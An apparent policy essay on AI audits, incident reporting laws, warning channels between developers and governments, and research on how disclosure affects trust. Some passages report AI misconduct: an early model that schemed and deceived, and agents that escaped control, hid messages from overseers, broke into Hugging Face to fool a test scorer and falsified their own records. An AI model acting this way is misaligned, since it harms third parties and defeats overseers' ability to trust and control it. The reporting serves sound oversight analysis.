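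A warning about a model's character is harder to act on. Also in 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic released a later version. The company said that much of the behaviour arose because the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that it had largely corrected this problem. Apollo's warning may have made the release safer, but Anthropic had noticed similar problems in its own tests and might have made the same corrections anyway.

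The largest known change to a release came from outside any formal audit. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 from every customer in June 2026, probably more because of a US government order than because of the weakness in its safeguards that reportedly prompted the order. A developer that learned of such a weakness privately could have fixed it while continuing to sell the model.

OpenAI made a bigger sacrifice when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, but it based that decision on its own alignment tests. METR, an outside group, disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, but this gave Anthropic no reason to hold a model back. None of these cases shows a developer giving up a profitable release solely because an independent auditor told it to.

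The known cases may give too favourable a picture, because companies wrote most of the accounts and have more reason to announce that they fixed a flaw in a day than that they ignored a warning. Testers who have signed confidentiality agreements may be unable to correct these accounts. But the cases may also miss some of the benefit of audits, because a developer that expects a strict audit may fix faults before the auditor arrives, much as Gujarat's factories cut their pollution once they faced accurate reports. The auditor would then find fewer faults, and nobody would attribute the improvement to the audit.

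Better records would help distinguish these possibilities. In Gujarat, researchers could link 8,627 factory inspections to 4,269 later warnings and penalties because the regulator kept a file on each plant. A similar file for each frontier developer would list every serious finding, when the company received it, what the company did and whether someone outside the company had checked the fix. A regulator could keep the dangerous details secret and still publish how many findings had led to a change.

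## Who tells whom about AI dangers, and does it prevent harm?

A regulator can keep a record of each developer's faults only if someone reports them. Usually the developer has to do this. It often learns of a failure weeks before anyone else, but it has reasons to keep quiet. Recent laws require some reports, and companies and governments have agreed to share others voluntarily.

A warning about an AI danger prevents harm only when it reaches someone who can act on it, such as an engineer who can repair the fault or a company that might be harmed next. The main channels for these warnings reach different people and offer different protection.

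| Channel | What people share | How soon | Protection | How it could reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to public | System cards, safety policies, incident reports | At release, or days to weeks after an incident | Developers can leave out secrets and dangerous details | Customers and researchers can spot weak precautions |
| Developer to government | Incident reports, risk summaries, early access to models | 24 hours to 15 days after an incident; up to 30 days before a release | Confidentiality rules | Officials can warn others or press for changes |
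| Developer to rival | Attacks, weaknesses, worrying abilities | No public deadline | A private agreement | Rivals can fix the same weakness |
| Outside researcher to developer | Security flaws, ways around safeguards | Usually before publication | Depends on the company's terms | The developer can repair the fault before attackers learn of it |
| State to state | Warnings of serious incidents | Undecided | Undecided | A government can prepare, and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack |

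### Reports the law requires

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety policy and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. They can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models in-house.

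New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice specifies how many days that means.

| Rules | Start | Deadline for reporting a serious incident to the government | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
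| European Union, AI Act and code | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

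These deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if this kills or injures someone or causes a catastrophe. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

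California's reporting law should clearly cover incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it does not. OpenAI calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models. The break-in hurt nobody. Some of the models did falsify parts of their own records, so the law's rule on deception might apply, but lawyers could argue for months about whether this showed a "materially" greater risk.

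### Early access for the US government

The federal government learns about new models mainly through voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

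By May, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of models with their safeguards removed. But The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that companies can withdraw at any time, and that the Center cannot demand a model or block a release. The testing works best when a developer wants to fix what the testers find, as OpenAI did with the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

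On June 2, President Trump ordered officials to write a broader framework within 60 days. It would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and would set out how officials must protect the developers' secrets. The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. The threshold that determines which models it covers is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

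Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train its model to stay just below a published threshold. Hiding the rest is harder to justify, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed rules they have never seen, and smaller developers cannot prepare for them. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" cannot govern such an important technology.

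The framework also seems to leave large gaps. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it excludes open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials, and that officials want to receive models as close to launch as possible. OpenAI would therefore have had no reason to submit the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

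### The Hugging Face incident, from first signs to new rules

OpenAI had its first chance to prevent the break-in about eight weeks before it caught the agents responsible. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, although they were supposed to work alone. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the store. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By July 8, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders handling the crash did not understand the significance of the messages.

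The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on July 16, before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on July 19 led investigators to the agents, and on July 20 they connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

OpenAI's leaders disclosed what had happened about a day after they understood it, so no reporting law would have sped up disclosure much. The harmful delay was inside the company, where warning signs that some people saw in May were slow to reach the people who could have stopped the tests.

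OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the models had broken in to get the solutions to their test. It then brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many already had the right answers but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have solved the problem.

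The outside investigation had serious limits, which Jackson and Ford (2026) call "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. OpenAI chose the period it covered, which began on June 26, and excluded its own response. The investigators therefore could not examine why the warning signs in May had not led to action. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and METR calls those agents "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR could tell readers if it thought something important was missing.

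METR also disclosed that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its wording and redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The worry is understandable, since OpenAI did not have to let anyone in, but it is also a good reason to give investigators a legal right of access.

OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. It estimates that its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring. Still, when another agent escaped in September, staff heard about it within minutes.

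Other organisations benefited more directly. OpenAI told the maker of the software store about the flaws its agents had exploited, so the maker could protect its other customers. It also warned the owners of other online services where agents had used people's accounts.

Within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Irregular, an outside testing company, said the same type of configuration mistake caused the incidents at both companies. A supplier can repeat a mistake with every developer it works for, so a quick warning from the first developer to notice it could protect the rest. The UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its own tests, two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

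The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. With a common log, researchers could look for causes that no single company has enough cases to identify.

### Warnings between rivals and from outsiders

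Developers already have a private channel for some warnings. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and new capabilities that could endanger the public. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The agreement did not initially include xAI or any Chinese developer. Because the channel is private, outsiders cannot tell how often a warning has led to a fix.

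Sharing information about a weakness is safer than sharing information about a capability. Rivals can protect their customers once they know how to block an attack, but the race models suggest that a company may cut corners to catch up if it learns it has fallen behind. The Forum's members could reduce this danger by describing a capability in only enough detail for others to test for it.

Outside researchers also find weaknesses, and telling only one company may leave others exposed. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests, and the same strings often worked on commercial models from other companies. Some researchers hesitate to look for such flaws because a company's terms of service may let it suspend their accounts. More than 350 people signed a 2024 letter asking developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research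 done in good faith.

Publicly disclosing a security flaw can lead a software company to fix it sooner. Arora and colleagues reported in 2010 that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is why security researchers often report a flaw to the company privately, set a deadline, such as 90 days, and publish the flaw when the deadline passes. An AI developer may need longer if the repair involves retraining a model, but a deadline would still discourage it from ignoring the report.

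### A hotline without rules

The United States and China announced a channel for warnings about AI incidents after their presidents met in September 2026. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained which incidents would count or what each would tell the other. The two governments were still developing the channel on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

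Commentators have compared communication between governments about AI dangers to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. A closer model is the agreement the two countries signed in 1971, which required each to notify the other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. An AI agreement could also specify which events countries must report, for example by requiring a warning when a model escapes its developer's control and attacks computers in the other country. Without such a warning, the country under attack might think the other government had ordered it.

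A hotline also works only if officials answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend modest exchanges of technical practices, with real experts in both delegations. Regular contact of this kind might make officials more willing to answer, though only slowly.

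### How much do companies disclose?

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of public disclosure. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics such as training data, compute, risk tests and how people use the models.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
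| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, and researchers' own searches for six |

The rise in 2024 was partly real, because companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average when researchers asked them to fill in reports. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several stricter. The team also added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14 each.

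The newcomers explain only part of the fall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) also reports lower scores for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, which lost 15.5 points on average, with Meta losing 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators may account for some of this, but a few companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much compute and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The Stanford team had not published a 2026 edition by early December.

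Companies disclose the least about their training data, their training compute, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. They publish many risk tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher on the index than others, though they may have been more open to begin with. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can disclose far more than the frontier developers do and stay in business. The score doesn't show that IBM's models are safer, because companies can earn points for disclosures unrelated to safety, such as their energy use.

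Few studies have checked compliance with the new laws on frontier AI. In a similar check, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary promises those companies had made to the White House. The average score was 53% overall, but only 17% on protecting model weights. The scores counted what companies had disclosed, so a company with good but secret security would have scored badly.

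SB 53 has already led to one public accusation. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The law made the dispute possible by requiring OpenAI to follow its published policy, but OpenAI had written the ambiguous wording itself. California will publish its first annual summary of incident reports in 2027, with the companies' names removed.

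### Why pilots report their mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United then warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

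The US aviation regulator responded with a scheme for reporting near misses, but pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the scheme. Its analysts remove names from the reports and send out warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

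Denmark's aviation system shows how much it can matter to protect people who report incidents. In 2001, Denmark gave aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported an incident, and made it an offence not to report one. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the new system's first year, up from 15 the year before. Denmark changed several things at once, but such a large increase probably means that controllers had not been reporting most incidents.

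Reporting more hazards does not necessarily prevent crashes. In the United States, the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while airlines and officials worked together on hazards they had found partly through voluntary reports. Cockpit warning systems and training also improved during those years, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from reporting.

AI developers could copy parts of aviation's incident reporting system. A neutral body could collect reports from employees and companies, remove their names and warn everyone else. However, there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one a report described. Protection from punishment also has to be narrower for a company than for a pilot, because a company can profit from the carelessness that caused an incident, whereas a pilot who hides a mistake may die from the next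 one. A sensible rule might reduce a company's fine if it reports an incident promptly and completely, but never excuse a company that knowingly broke its safety policy.

California's law has only some of these features. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests and protects certain employees who raise concerns, but it does not guarantee leniency to a company that reports its own failure. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as possible.

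### When nobody contributes or nobody reads

Banks, hospitals, power companies and others share warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres, which spread after a US presidential directive in 1998. If attackers use the same method against several banks, the first victim's warning can protect the others. Since 2015, a federal law has shielded companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share such warnings, although Congress let it lapse for six weeks in late 2025.

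Legal protection has not been enough to make companies contribute. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn showed in a 2003 economic model that sharing can improve security while saving money, but that each company would rather receive warnings than give them. The government's automated sharing system later had this problem, and most participants contributed nothing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that warnings shared through the system had fallen by 93% in two years, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. Inspectors had earlier found that many warnings lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

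The Frontier Model Forum is small enough for members to notice if a company takes information without sharing any, and they could exclude it. A government office that receives reports from dozens of developers would need enough experts to read them. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. If it receives a technical report about a deceptive model and files it without acting on it, the developer will have met its deadline without making anyone safer. OpenAI's staff similarly saw the warning signs in May but didn't stop the tests.

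### What to leave out

Disclosure can also help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found in 2006 that attacks jumped when a software company released a patch for a flaw that had been secret until then. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. An AI company that runs its model on its own servers can reduce this risk by repairing the model for every customer at once before disclosing the flaw. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and no patch can undo the publication of a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. Reports on biological weapons risks should therefore go only to the people who need them.

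Trade secrets are a harder problem. A developer can explain a gap in its network filters without helping rivals build better models. But if a model misbehaves because of how the developer trained it, a useful explanation may reveal the training methods the company most wants to hide. For example, OpenAI let METR print only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase others.

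Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit reports have a redacted version and a complete one. Incident reports could have both, plus a third version for rival developers that describes the cause and the fix. An independent investigator could confirm that the shorter versions were not misleading, much as METR told readers whether OpenAI's redactions mattered.

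## Do people trust an AI system more when they are told about it?

Few members of the public read incident reports or audits. People usually learn about AI from smaller pieces of information. For example, a medical tool may show a doctor which part of a scan looks suspicious, a designer may admit to using AI for a logo, or a newspaper may report that AI can now detect a cancer. Researchers have tested how each kind of information affects trust, but they often group all three together as "transparency".

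The answer depends on what people are told, because different kinds of information affect trust in different things. An explanation of how a system reached an answer helps someone decide whether to believe that answer. Learning that a person or organisation used AI may change people's opinion of that person or organisation. News of what AI can do affects their view of the technology in general. For example, a student could trust a professor less for grading essays with AI and still believe that the grades are right.

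### How the system reached its answer

*Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?* (Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt, 2020) describes an experiment in which 200 people classified short texts as positive or negative and were paid for each correct answer. An AI tool suggested an answer. The researchers varied whether participants also saw the words that mattered most to the tool's decision, such as "wonderful" in a positive text, and whether they saw its confidence score, such as 65% or 98%.

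People who received more information followed the tool significantly less often and made more mistakes as a result. The tool was often right even when its confidence was low, but participants who saw a low score tended to reject its answer. If a score of 65% is accurate, the tool is nearly twice as likely to be right as wrong, so a person should overrule it only if they are more than 65% sure of their own reading.

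The extra information often did not help people notice the tool's errors. Biessmann and colleagues report that participants made up to six times as many mistakes by following wrong suggestions as by ignoring correct ones. Participants became more suspicious of the tool in general, rather than of the particular answers they needed to doubt.

BHT Berlin's *Transparency in machine learning* describes earlier work by the same research group, from 2018, in which transparency often increased trust and substantially improved how well people worked with AI.

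Park and Yoon's *AI algorithm transparency, pipelines for trust not prisms* (2025) also supports transparency, though less directly than its title suggests. In their online experiment, participants learned either a lot or a little about how an algorithm worked, and the issue mattered either more or less to them. People with a negative attitude to AI generally trusted the company behind the system less. High transparency weakened that link, mainly when the issue mattered more to people.

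Park and Yoon conclude that transparency can win over sceptics, but a weaker link does not by itself mean that trust rose. For example, if sceptics rate the company 3 out of 7 and enthusiasts rate it 5 when transparency is low, more transparency could halve the gap by either raising the sceptics' rating to 4 or lowering the enthusiasts' rating to 4.

Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, found no benefit from transparency. They showed 240 people a mock-up of an invented sleep app, SleepOptima, and told each group who or what would process the user's data: a human expert, an AI system that people could interpret, or one that they could not. The three groups did not differ significantly in how willing they said they would be to share 14 kinds of information, including details of their mental health and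 sex lives.

The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they could not simply pick a convenient analysis afterwards. However, each group had only about 80 people, and a comparison of two groups that size would miss a small effect, of a fifth of a standard deviation, about three times in four. Participants also never received advice from the app, so they were only told that it could explain its answers and had no actual explanation to judge.

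*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of systems older than today's chatbots. The average correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This means that differences in explainability would account for about 4% of the differences in trust. The spread of the results suggests that the true correlation varies with the setting, from almost nothing to nearly 0.4. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who already trust a system find its explanations clearer.

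### When less trust is better

A fall in trust is bad only if the system deserved that trust. To find out, researchers need to measure reliance (how often people follow the system) and whether people follow the system when it is right.

Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. Someone who accepts every answer will also get 70 right. If an explanation leads that person to reverse 20 of the answers, their score will depend on how many of those 20 were wrong.

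| What the explanation does | Answers followed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the person accepts everything) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Exposes many of the tool's errors | 80 | 2 | 18 | 86 |
| Makes the person uneasy about the tool in general | 80 | 14 | 6 | 62 |

Reliance falls by a fifth in both of the lower rows. In one, the person gains 16 correct answers because they learned from the explanation where the tool was faulty. In the other, they lose 8 because they rejected answers almost at random. The two cases would look the same in an experiment that reported only how often people followed the tool.

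The same fall in reliance would do harm if the tool were very accurate. If it got 95 of 100 answers right, a person who rejected 20 would reject at least 15 right ones. Even someone who caught all five errors would end up with 85 right answers.

The participants in Biessmann and colleagues' experiment were closer to the bottom row of the table. Their lower reliance was a failure because it made them less accurate. It would have been a success if they had rejected mainly wrong answers. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who similarly argue that models people can interpret may create distrust, and that the purpose of such models is to let users "discern whether to trust them".

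### Being told that someone used AI

People who disclose that they used AI are usually trusted less. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona article, describes research with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

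Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when disclosures used softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell less, but still fell, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, for example after running the work through an AI detector. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than silence depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust in a designer by 20 points and exposure lowers it by 40 (an invented figure). A designer who cared only about being trusted would do better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above one half. A rule that requires disclosure, with no reliable way to catch those who ignore it, could therefore leave honest people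 less trusted than those who hide their AI use.

*The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar trade-off in a study of public health messages with 1,500 participants. People who were told from the start that AI had written the message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution's credibility held up. When people learned about the AI only afterwards, they trusted the source much less. Those who received a professional-quality message without disclosure did not suspect AI, so an institution's undisclosed use of AI might well go unnoticed.

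This result is worrying for anyone who wants people to act on health advice. If the message was accurate, the public lost useful information because the institution was honest, though the extra doubt might have protected some readers if AI had introduced errors.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, examined why admitting to AI use lowers trust so much. It included a vignette experiment, in which people judge invented descriptions whose details the researchers vary at random. Disclosure made the work seem less typical of how people do such a job, which in turn made the worker seem less committed and less authentic, and so less trustworthy. A better AI model would not necessarily change these judgements, which are mostly about the person, because someone can produce excellent work with AI and still seem to have taken a shortcut.

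Readers may also react more to being told that AI was used than to the work itself. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no significant change in trust when readers weren't told that AI had altered posts. It also cites a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which trust fell when human work was wrongly labelled as written with AI's help. Readers in these studies were therefore poor judges of whether AI was involved, and their distrust did not reliably match the quality of the text.

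A much larger body of research compares people's responses to AI with their responses to humans doing the same job. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. If you picked at random one person responding to AI and one responding to a human, the person responding to AI would have the more favourable response about 44% of the time.

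Past results vary so widely around the average that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a strong aversion to AI (−1.20) to a fairly strong preference for it (0.78). Aversion seems to be fading, with an average of −0.42 in research from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in research from 2020 onwards. The penalty that Schilke and Reimann found could also fade as AI use becomes normal, but their experiments cannot show whether it will.

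### Being told what AI can do

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in March and April 2024 with 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel. Participants read three short texts, on language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about advances in AI, and half about other scientific advances in the same fields. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance.

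| Field | The AI text | The comparison text | Difference in trust (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, still in preclinical studies | −0.23 |
| Relationships | Chatbot companions such as Replika | The roles of oxytocin and dopamine in romantic love | −1.22 |

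People trusted the AI advance less in every field, but the gap was smallest in medicine, where mistakes could do the most harm. Nikolova and Angrisani had thought high stakes might make people warier of AI. People may have cared more about the benefit, since an algorithm that finds cancer early has an obvious use.

Men and women also reacted differently. In medicine, women trusted the AI advance about 0.35 standard deviations less than the other advance, while men trusted it only 0.03 less. The researchers looked for such differences only after seeing the main results, so this finding needs another test.

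Participants in the experiment trusted these AI advances less than the alternatives, but this doesn't show that learning about AI lowered their trust in it. Every participant read about some kind of advance, and nobody rated their trust in AI before reading, so the AI texts might have raised trust in AI, lowered it or left it unchanged.

The texts also differed in more than whether they involved AI. The relationships text about AI described a product that imitates a partner, while the other described what happens in the brain when people fall in love. Readers may feel that trusting the AI text means approving of people dating chatbots, while trusting the other only requires believing a scientific finding. This could explain much of the largest gap. The gap was much smaller for the cancer texts, which are a fairer comparison because both described a medical technology.

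Teaching people how AI works might do little to close the gap in trust, even if they come to understand it better. Nikolova and Angrisani estimated how much of the gap four reactions could explain. In medicine, differences in how well people felt they understood the advance explained almost none of it, while lower excitement about AI explained about half. Of the four reactions, fear mattered most for language, and doubts about the benefit to humanity mattered most for relationships. These estimates are less certain than the gaps themselves because the researchers did not vary people's emotions directly.

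### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure trust. Of Atf and Lewis's 90 studies, 60 mainly used surveys and questionnaires. A survey can record a general feeling that has little effect on what someone does. In the research that Zehnle and colleagues combined, only 15% of the results measured behaviour, and only 5% came from real-world settings. Even Rosenberger and colleagues asked people what data they would share instead of observing what they shared, and people often give away data they say they want to protect.

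Some studies do find that disclosure changes behaviour. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on research by Koli Patil and Rice (2026), who used data from Meta and experiments to study advertisements. Disclosing AI use reduced the share of people who clicked on an advertisement by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised machines' efficiency.

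Disclosure that lowers trust can also make readers more careful. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles with three levels of disclosure about AI use: none, one line or a detailed account. The detailed account lowered both trust and subscriptions, while the single line left them about the same as no disclosure. But readers also checked sources most often after the detailed account and least often with no disclosure, and a reader who checks more sources is better placed to catch an error.

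The amount of detail in a disclosure can therefore matter as much as whether there is one, though its effect varies. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China. A simple label increased their trust in AI accounts that replied to social media posts, but reduced their trust in news posts with AI-generated images. A more detailed label reduced engagement overall. Pupils who seldom used the internet benefited most from the simple label, while heavy users responded better to details. Each group had only about 20 pupils, so these results are only suggestive.

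People's existing views affect how they respond to the same information. In the sleep app experiment, people who trusted AI more in general were more willing to share their data, especially with the system described as transparent. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed 990 evaluations of writing and found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 87% of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32% in the United States, so the results of an experiment in one country may not hold in the other.

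The task matters too. Disclosing AI authorship did the most damage in social and personal writing, where readers felt that using AI showed a lack of sincerity and effort. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which combined 442 results, offers the broader explanation that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. They might welcome an AI that checks a tax return but resent one that writes even a good letter of condolence.

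An explanation can also be wrong, because a model's written reasoning does not always show how it actually reached its answer. A fluent but false explanation could persuade someone to accept an error they would otherwise have caught, and this would count as a success in an experiment that measured only trust. Researchers could detect this by planting some wrong answers and reporting how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong.

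## Do people trust AI companies more when they disclose or are checked?

People who use an AI tool can sometimes check its answers against another source, but hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can check whether the company is careful. The public has to rely on what the company discloses or on what outsiders who have examined it report.

In experiments, disclosure and checks both usually raise trust. But participants have nearly always judged invented companies and products, so researchers know much more about how people react to a promise of openness or a seal of approval than about how they react to a real audit.

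### Grading imaginary companies

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a vignette experiment with 600 people in Singapore. Each company had five attributes with three possible versions each, which makes 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 companies. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice and analysed the other 27, for a total of 16,200 grades.

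The table shows how much each version raised a company's average grade compared with the worst version of the same attribute.

| Attribute | Worst version | Middle version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Does not explain how its technology works | Explains selectively: +0.87 | Explains fully: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Does not envision benefits for society and ignores customers' feedback | Envisions benefits but ignores feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
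| Standards | Follows its own | Follows national ones: +0.47 | Follows international ones: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little public data | A lot of public data: +0.43 | A little data made for the task: +0.02 (not significant) |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in certain complex ones: +0.12 | Also works in a variety of complex ones: +0.14 |

A company rated worst on every factor would get a grade of about 2.9. Full explanations alone would raise that to 4.7, while the best reliability alone would raise it only to 3.0. Combining full explanations with attention to feedback added about 0.4 beyond their separate effects. The article does not give the range of the grading scale, so these gains are more useful for comparing the factors than as individual figures.

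In a second task, participants chose which of two companies they trusted more. Each company was good in one respect and average in the rest. Participants picked the transparent company 72% of the time, the benevolent one 65% and the reliable one 38%.

Prissé and colleagues conclude that people care less about technical performance than about openness and goodwill. The study's design doesn't quite support this, because even the least reliable company made technology that worked in standard environments, so nobody graded a company whose product was often wrong or dangerous. The researchers explain the result by suggesting that people assumed the technology would be good enough for their everyday needs. That seems likely, but people would stop assuming it after a serious accident.

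Participants also never saw an explanation of any technology. They trusted the company more after reading only that it provided one. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may have expected others to examine the technology and warn them of any problem. If so, they trusted the company because of scrutiny that might never happen. Explaining how a product works is also unlikely to embarrass a company, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would trust one that published a report on how its model had escaped.

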